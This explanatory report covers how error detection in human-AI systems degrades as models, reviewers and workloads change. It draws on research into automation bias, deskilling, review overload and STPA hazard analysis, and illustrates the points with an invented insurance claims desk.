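# Managing risk and investing in error detection when people and AI systems both change

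## Why can more errors get through when the AI improves?

A human-AI system is an AI, the people who use and check it, and the procedures that connect them, considered as one unit. Such systems now draft insurance decisions, write software and prepare legal documents, and a person is usually still the main safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues examined 86 deployed systems in 26 fields and found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation.

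Managing risk in a system of people and AI means finding the ways it can do harm and keeping them under control. Investing in error detection means deciding how much time and money to spend on catching wrong outputs before they take effect. Factories, airlines and chemical plants have done both for decades. But with AI, the model, the people and the workload can all change within months, so a check that was good enough last year may no longer be, even though the check itself hasn't changed.

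Hazard, incident and near miss are terms from safety engineering that recur throughout this subject. In an invented example, an AI at an insurer drafts a decision on each claim, and human reviewers approve or correct the draft. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, such as reviewers being so busy that they approve drafts without opening the policy. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, such as refusing a valid claim and leaving a family without the money. A near miss is an event that could well have become an incident but did not, such as a wrong refusal that a clerk happens to notice before the letter goes out.

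### The arithmetic of escaped errors

An escaped error is a wrong output that passes every check and takes effect. Besides the volume of work and the AI's error rate, two quantities determine how many there are. Coverage is the share of outputs that are checked at all. The catch rate is the share of the errors put before a check that the check finds. Then:

escaped errors = volume × AI error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

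Volume times error rate gives the number of errors the AI makes. Coverage times catch rate gives the share of those errors that the check finds, and the bracket gives the share it misses. The formula assumes that staff correct every error they find, and that errors are as common among the unchecked outputs as among the checked ones. An organisation that sends its riskiest outputs to reviewers will let fewer errors through than the formula predicts.

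*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review in patent offices, courts and journals, uses the same expression with different symbols. The number of undetected errors is Vp(1 − d), where V is volume, p is the probability of an error and d is the probability that review detects it. The institution observes only Vpd errors.

Here is the invented claims desk in figures. Reviewers check every draft, so coverage is 100% throughout.

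| Invented claims desk, per month | Year 1 | Year 2, better model | Year 2, volume tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| AI error rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors the AI makes | 500 | 200 | 600 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 80 | 240 |
| Errors escaped | 100 | 120 | 360 |

More errors get through even though the model has improved a great deal. If the number of claims had stayed constant, the reviewers could have held escapes at 100 by catching half of the errors. At 30,000 claims, they would have to catch five in six, a higher rate than they achieved in year 1.

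The row a manager sees is the number of caught errors, which falls from 400 to 80. We would expect that drop from a better model, but also from reviewers who have stopped looking. The manager can't tell from this count which explanation is right, and the desk can't see the row that would distinguish them unless someone measures it.

The third column is arguably unfair, because the desk is also serving three times as many people. The share of decisions that are wrong is 1% in year 1 and 1.2% in both versions of year 2, so each claimant's odds of getting a wrong decision stay about the same when volume triples. Naito replies that where errors do severe harm, tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures. In his example, applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The right measure depends on who bears the cost,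 and the insurer's bill for correcting mistakes depends on the number of errors.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors when a model improves because people who seldom meet an error tend to check less. Even the AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) checked more as the stated error rate rose. The catch rate can also fall when every reviewer is as careful as before, because some errors are harder to find than others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the draft never mentions. A reviewer can check errors of commission against the record, but nothing in the draft points to an omission, so finding one means redoing the work. If a new model mostly eliminates errors of commission, the average catch rate drops because more of the remaining errors are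 omissions.

### Four things that move

Each term in the formula depends on something that changes. Safety researchers use the word "drift" for a gradual change in the AI, the people, the work or the procedures that nobody decided on as a safety matter. Such a change can still be deliberate. Someone at the insurer decided to take on 30,000 claims, but treated it as a commercial decision.

A new version of an AI model can score higher on average and still get wrong what its predecessor got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) study these "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of the Qwen model answered the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and its successor answered the howler monkey. On a set of basic programming problems, the older models had solved between 121 and 296,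 depending on the pair of versions, and each update lost between 17 and 40 of those solutions. These were small open models running without an explicit reasoning phase, so the rates may not carry over to the largest systems. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) finds the same pattern when models judge whether a document answers a query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements the older model had got right. Going back would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, so the upgrade was worth having. But it changed where the errors occur, so a reviewer who checks where the old model tended to fail can miss the new ones.

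The AI can also change while the model stays the same, because it receives new data, it stores memories of earlier sessions, or its supplier adjusts the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in the company's programming assistant. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, so the detection delay, the time between an error or incident and the organisation's discovery of it, was at most about two weeks. The bug was found quickly in large part because users complained, whereas people who receive a wrong insurance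 decision may not know that it is wrong.

The people who check the AI's work can change too. Suppose a reviewer at the invented desk who settled claims by hand for fifteen years retires, and her successor has only ever corrected drafts. Headcount and written procedure stay the same, but the reviewer's ability has changed. The remaining reviewers may suffer deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through lack of practice. They may also come to rely on the system too much. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how far people rely on a system and how far they should. Satisfactory use increases reliance day after day, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and the paper is a perspective piece without new data.

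As AI improves, the work left for people to check can get harder, as when an insurer automates the simple claims and leaves the disputed ones to staff. More often, there is more to check. The best-documented example comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they join the product. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

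Both terms inside the formula's bracket were then probably changing. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share covered by automated monitors (software, often an AI model, that checks another system's outputs or actions) rose from about 19% to about 84%. Nobody knows whether more errors escaped. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and fixes after release stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they also point out that such measures miss defects and incidents.

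In Naito's model, reviewers can properly check every output only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the hours of review each one needs, and C is the hours reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unchecked or each gets less attention. If reviewers at the invented desk had reached only half of the 30,000 drafts, 480 errors would have escaped instead of 360. Naito has not calibrated his model against data, but this part of it is little more than arithmetic.

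Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) felt pressure to review code faster, and reported that the size and volume of AI-driven changes led to shallow or missed reviews. Shallow reviews are exceptions at first. Long before AI, safety researchers studied how such exceptions become normal practice.

### How shortcuts become the procedure

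The standard account comes from Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. Beyond the third, performance is no longer functionally acceptable and accidents happen. Instructions never settle every detail, so people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Management's pressure to cut costs pushes these variations away from the first boundary, and people's preference for less effort pushes them away from the second. The result is a "systematic migration" towards the third.

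Rasmussen argues that people don't notice the approaching edge because well-designed systems have several defences, one behind another, so breaching one has no immediate visible effect. At the invented desk, reviewers begin by opening the policy for every draft, then only for large claims, then only when something looks odd. On any given day nothing happens, because 98 drafts in 100 are right anyway. Meanwhile the audit team may have cut its samples because it believes the reviewers are thorough. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts others have taken, and neither group can see the other's. Rasmussen traces this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in different departments and at different times had each been cutting costs in their own area.

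Rasmussen argues that removing the particular slip that set off an accident achieves little, because another slip would probably have done the same later. He also has little faith in wider safety margins, because people adapt to them and use them up, or in safety campaigns, because they work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He thinks a more promising approach is to identify the boundaries of safe operation explicitly and make them visible to the people working near them. For a claims desk, that would mean knowing what share of errors it catches.

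Rasmussen drew his evidence from inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it leaves out organisations that cut the same corners and came to no harm. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his account is coherent, but not how often or how fast real workplaces drift.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how people come to regard the new position as normal, which the picture of pressures leaves out. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because of a fault in the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules but found an organisation that consistently followed its own decision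 procedure. Engineers examined the seals after each flight, fixed any problems and flew again. As the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers advised against launching below 53°F, they lacked the data to persuade managers, and the launch went ahead at 36°F.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her book on how engineers and managers together came to define the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" despite continual evidence to the contrary. They took each safe return as support for their last decision. In the same way, a reviewer who approves a draft without reading it can take the absence of complaints as support for that decision.

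### Why a test before launch cannot settle the matter

Suppose the insurer tests the new model before year 2, finds an error rate of 2% against the old 5%, and approves the change. That test measures only one term of the formula. A more careful insurer tests the whole desk, with reviewers at work, in the first week. The reviewers still have their habits from the old model and catch 80% of errors, so errors get through at a rate of 40 a month, the lowest the desk has ever had. The test is accurate, but the conclusion drawn from it stops holding as the reviewers adjust to a model that is nearly always right and the rate rises to 120 a month.

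Testing can also miss problems that already exist when the tests are run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, to handle varied uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. Thorough testing of multi-step behaviour also costs more than most deployers can afford. Even a well-resourced developer can miss the effect of a small change. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. A broader set of evaluations, run after complaints, showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company withdrew the instruction.

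The kinds of failure also change over time. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) found that workplace incidents involving AI that prioritized speed declined over time, while those involving "imaginative" AI increased, probably because of generative models. Their database rests mostly on news reports, so part of the shift may reflect what journalists found interesting. Still, a test suite written for the older failures would have done little to catch court cases invented by AI.

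### Gains that come from a falling benchmark

An organisation that keeps measuring can still mislead itself through its choice of comparison. The usual comparison is between people with AI and people without it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which people's score with AI falls from 90 to 85, while the same people's score without it falls from 80 to 70. The reported benefit of AI rises from 10 points to 15, even though people perform worse both with and without it.

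The change in the gap equals the change in the assisted score minus the change in the benchmark, here −5 − (−10) = +5, so the gap widens whenever the benchmark falls more than the assisted score. Heydari's stricter comparison sets the team against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. If the AI alone scores a constant 75, that gap is 90 − 80 = 10 at the start and 85 − 75 = 10 at the end. This comparison no longer gives a false impression of progress, but the constant gap still hides the team's five-point loss, which shows only in the assisted score itself, measured on work of constant difficulty.

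Testing people without the AI for a day doesn't help much either, because it measures what they can do now, after months of assisted work. It can't show what they would have been able to do if they had spent those months practising. Heydari argues that finding this out requires following people over time under each way of working.

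## Do people get worse at catching errors when they work with AI?

People often get worse at catching errors when they work with AI, although most of the evidence comes from studies shorter than those Heydari calls for. Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors because errors become rare, they trust the AI, their skills fade or never form, or they have too much to review. Separating these causes is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another.

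People also miss many errors to begin with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of them. They caught omissions about as often as plain mistakes, which suggests that omissions aren't especially hard for people to spot, though they were for the AI judges the paper tested. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, some of which were fabricated citations. These figures can't show whether people are getting worse at catching errors.

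### Rare errors are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs without any AI. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that researchers have also found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

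Habit may be part of the explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer "nothing there" can come to give that answer too quickly. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

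The effect looks smaller if we count errors instead of percentages. Among 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss 35 of the 500 targets at 50% prevalence and three of the ten targets at 1% prevalence. If the volume of work and the share people check stay constant, more errors escape only when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. In Wolfe's experiments, the miss rate grew about fourfold while targets became 50 times rarer. At the invented claims desk, the miss rate tripled, from 20% to 60%, while the error rate fell by a factor of only 2.5, so more errors escaped. Rarity alone would probably offset only part of the gain from a better model, so the desk's worse result probably has at least one other cause.

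One kind of error can become rare while others stay common. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific items and any member of a general category at the same time. When category members made up only 20% of the targets, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific items. Categories are harder to search for in general, but the gap closed when category members were four times as common as the specific items. A reviewer who has learned to look for misread dates may similarly miss a misread exclusion because that error is rarer.

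Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several labellers' judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not where targets were rare and each labeller missed more than half of them. In that case, majority voting increases the miss rate. If three reviewers at the invented desk each missed 60% of errors independently, a majority vote would miss about 65%. If a single objection were enough to stop a draft, the desk would miss only the errors that all three reviewers missed, about 22%, but it would have more false alarms.

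The closest test with AI output is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, in which people checked boxes that a mock machine-learning model had drawn around letters in an image. As the model became more accurate, participants became faster and more accurate overall, but also more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. The experiment can't show whether they became more likely to miss these errors because errors were rarer or because they trusted the model more, since a more accurate model leads to both.

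### Trust in the AI lowers scrutiny

"Automation complacency" means watching an automated system less closely than one should, and "automation bias" means accepting its advice despite contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, appraises the experiment that gives the clearest figures on automation bias, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

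Rare errors can't explain this, since three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong. But Sánchez doesn't treat the figures as an estimate of what happens in a clinic, because the AI was simulated, the ratings had no consequences, and real products err far less often. The weakness also isn't specific to AI advice, since in another experiment he cites, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

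People also tend to take the absence of an AI warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% working alone and 39% with the AI. This drop is nearly as large as the one assumed for the invented desk, from 80% to 40%, though the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier research on computer prompts. Accurate prompts help readers find cancers, but when the system fails, readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms.

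### Skill can fade, or never form

If reviewers lose skill by relying on AI (deskilling), they would catch fewer errors even when they distrust the AI and have plenty of time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop.

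A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had worked with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

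Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested doctors at different moments. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish loss may therefore come from a temporary habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since their results didn't improve while they had it. The trial could also have missed a modest loss, because some of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase.

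*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures in the later independent work of doctors trained with AI. This is only a hint of improvement, because the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

People who are still learning a skill face a different risk, which is that they never acquire it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface; a second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers; and a third had no AI. The results below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.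 During practice, access to GPT Base improved performance by 48% and access to GPT Tutor improved it by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely removed this penalty, even though both versions ran on GPT-4, so the harm came from how students used the model. PsyPost reports a marked mismatch between how much the students thought they had learned and how they performed.

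In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to a reviewer's job. They had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI and then take a quiz. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. According to The Decoder, the programmers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the core concepts. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered months later.

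The reviewer in the invented example who has only ever corrected drafts resembles the programmers who learned with AI. But neither experiment then had participants check an AI's work. The claim that their weaker skills would have made them catch a smaller share of errors is an inference, though a small one in the case of debugging.

### Volume outruns attention

In a study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, when reviewers' load doubled, the median reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment, as if reviewers had a fixed amount of close attention to give. There is little sign that they were especially careless with the AI's work. Among changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to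 approval.

The rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat, which is evidence against a simple decline in people's ability to catch errors. However, a flat rate can still mean more reversals when developers make more changes. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reversals per developer had grown 1.4-fold and total changes per developer had grown 1.8-fold. Where harm depends on how many bad changes reach customers, the increase in reversals matters even though the rate was flat.

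Evidence from other companies and projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Comments fell sharply in both groups, so overload looks like a better explanation than special trust in AI, though some changes in the second group probably had AI help that left no trace.

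*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes written jointly by people and AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. Both can be true if teams accept many AI changes without an explicit review and put more effort into the ones they do review.

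Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much with AI as without it. But they said that with AI they step through code with a debugger less, review fewer of their colleagues' changes and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do.

### When people and AI catch more together

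MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, is the best reason to doubt that working with AI generally makes people miss more. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to a standard reading by two radiologists or to an AI-supported one. Heydari explains that the AI helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and also helped them detect cancer. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 with standard reading, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which an earlier reading may have missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. This showed that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and it doesn't show how years of AI-supported reading affect radiologists' own skill.

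These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong prompts misled radiologists. A programme can find more cancers overall if its prompts are right often enough, even though radiologists do worse on the cases where the AI fails. If the AI sends the riskier images to two readers, cancers also make up a larger share of the images that two people read.

How easily a person can check the output probably matters too. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking a diagnosis might explain why access to the model helped so little, but the trial didn't test this. If the explanation is right,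 a drafted insurance decision would also be hard to check, unless the draft points to the clause it relies on.

Experiments may also underestimate people when they give them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials and never told participants the correct answers. Only ten studies included conditions that gave the correct answer after each case.

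Berger and colleagues found that when people got AI explanations but no feedback, the team performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than its better member (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, the team performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern could have other causes. If feedback does matter, many workplaces are at a disadvantage, because a reviewer who approves a wrong refusal may never find out that it was wrong.

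### What the evidence offers on remedies

Explaining an AI's recommendations to its users is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Heydari cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations without helping them tell which were right. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. Berger's analysis suggests that explanations help mainly where people find out afterwards whether the AI was right.

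Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer at least have their own view to compare with it. The closest evidence is from Buçinca and colleagues, whom Heydari cites for interfaces that made people engage more deliberately. These interfaces reduced over-reliance but demanded more effort. Reviewers who judge first may also rely on the AI too little. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that some physicians stuck to their first impression and dismissed the model's correct suggestions. Judging all 30,000 claims first would also use up much of the time the AI saves, so a desk might do this only for the claims where a mistake does the most harm.

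Regular unaided practice may not be enough to prevent deskilling. The endoscopists in the Polish study were still performing colonoscopies without AI between the assisted ones, and their detection fell in those unaided procedures, though AI may not have caused the drop. A longer unbroken spell without AI might do more, but the Norwegian trial can't confirm this because its doctors showed no loss to recover from. The evidence is better for beginners, since Bastani's tutor preserved most of the learning by making students attempt the problems themselves.

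The findings on mind wandering suggest a reason to rotate reviewers before their attention drifts. Rotating them into settling claims by hand would also give them practice. But Dewis and colleagues studied lapses of attention, not rotation, so it is still a guess that rotation would help reviewers.

Limits on review load have a firmer basis. *Errors in visual search* finds that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and concludes that little may help except more time and attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Making people slow down didn't work, nor did having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. An organisation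 could do something similar by placing known errors in the work and measuring how many reviewers catch. A study by He and colleagues recommends that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer. The study shows why such limits might be needed, but it didn't test them.

Telling reviewers how the system fails is an inexpensive way to help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that knowing the drawbacks of computer prompts beforehand reduced over-reliance on them and kept their benefit. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. General training may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course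 on AI. Those who received erroneous advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### How fast skill is lost and regained

The Polish study covers the three months after AI was introduced, so it can't show whether detection kept falling, levelled off or recovered. The Norwegian trial covers about a year for most of the experienced doctors' procedures and about two years for the beginners'. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. They warn, however, that doctors may improve with experience over such a period, which could hide a loss. Heydari's problem applies here too, because a doctor whose detection rate stays level might have improved without the AI.

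Larger datasets don't yet fill the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. Records of AI use are large enough, but they show people applying skills they already have, not whether they are learning new ones.

How quickly people lose and regain unaided skill affects what an employer should do now. If the skill returns after a few weeks of practice, the insurer can wait until its catch rate falls and then retrain its reviewers. If recovery takes years, or if new reviewers never acquire the skill, the insurer would have to start protecting that skill while it still employs people who can settle a claim by hand.

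## How are hazards found in advance, and when must the analysis be redone?

An insurer can use a hazard analysis to look for weaknesses, such as reviewers who lack time or practice, before they lead to wrong refusals. A hazard analysis is a methodical search for the ways a system can become unsafe. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits a human-AI system well because it covers managers, reviewers and software in a single analysis.

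Older methods look mainly for components that can fail, so they can miss accidents in which no part breaks and the software meets its requirements. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the engines on touchdown. Sensors in the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for such sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

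### The four steps at a claims desk

An STPA analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. At the invented claims desk, a family with a valid claim might go without its money, or the insurer might pay claims it doesn't owe. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the desk issues a refusal the policy doesn't support. The analyst assumes that the family won't get the refusal overturned on appeal, although some families would.

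STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than many safety engineers do. Overworked reviewers, for example, would count as a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, because an analyst who starts from one cause can easily overlook the others. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. Here, the desk must not issue a refusal the policy doesn't support. If it does, a second constraint requires it to detect and correct the refusal before the family suffers. An insurer that relies on appeals to find wrong refusals would miss those that people don't appeal.

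The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set staffing and targets for the reviewers, the reviewers approve or correct drafts, and the AI proposes a decision on each claim. Each of these controllers acts on a picture of the situation, which STPA analysts call a process model, and feedback is supposed to keep it accurate. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's crash to a process model that wrongly showed the spacecraft already on the ground.

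Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw. For the claims desk, it shows that reviewers and their managers learn about missed errors only if a claimant appeals.

The analyst then takes each instruction or decision in the drawing and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example from the invented claims desk |
|---|---|
| Not given | A reviewer leaves a correct payment unapproved while the family needs the money |
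| Wrongly given | A reviewer approves a refusal when the policy covers the loss |
| Mistimed | A reviewer approves a refusal before the claimant's documents arrive |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Managers end the double-checking of a new model before its typical errors have shown up |

The last row applies only to actions that continue for some time, so it has no example about approving a draft. Every entry includes the circumstances because approving a draft is usually the right thing to do. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that any unsafe action fits into one of them, though an analyst can still miss some unsafe actions.

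In the final step, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe action to the scenarios that could produce it. One such action is a reviewer approving the refusal of a claim that the policy covers. In one scenario, a new version of the AI model drafts a refusal that quotes a genuine exclusion but leaves out an add-on the family bought to restore the cover. The reviewer looks up the exclusion, finds it and approves the refusal. To guard against this, the insurer could have the policy database, rather than the model, list every add-on beside the draft.

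In another scenario the reviewer has the whole policy on her screen and doesn't read it. After hundreds of correct drafts she believes the model handles this kind of claim well. Nobody tells her about the refusals she wrongly approved, so nothing corrects that belief. Telling reviewers which of their decisions were wrong would address this cause better than reminding them to be careful.

Managers can also cause the wrong approval. They see the number of caught errors fall from 400 to 80 a month, conclude that drafts need less checking, and triple the volume without hiring anyone, so each draft gets a third of the time. The reviewer who approves the wrong refusal is working at the pace her managers set, so retraining her would achieve little. The remedy is a constraint that stops managers from raising the volume until they know what share of errors the reviewers catch.

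Harm can follow even when the reviewer decides correctly. Suppose she rejects a draft refusal, but the letter system automatically sends any refusal that is 48 hours old. STPA analysts search separately for cases like this, where someone gives the right instruction and the system doesn't carry it out. Beginners can get stuck when building scenarios, so Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for them in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. The structure also makes gaps easier to find.

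### Starting from failures instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, considers how each could fail and traces the effects. At the claims desk, this would identify failures such as a scanner dropping a page or a server going down. Teams commonly rank the failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect, to help decide what to fix first.

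The scenario about managers would probably not appear in an FMEA, because the model works as specified, the reviewers keep pace and the managers meet their target. STPA has gaps too. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, assigns FMEA, not STPA, to problems that make a system unreliable but not unsafe. An insurer would still want to know about such problems, for example a server that fails repeatedly without causing harm.

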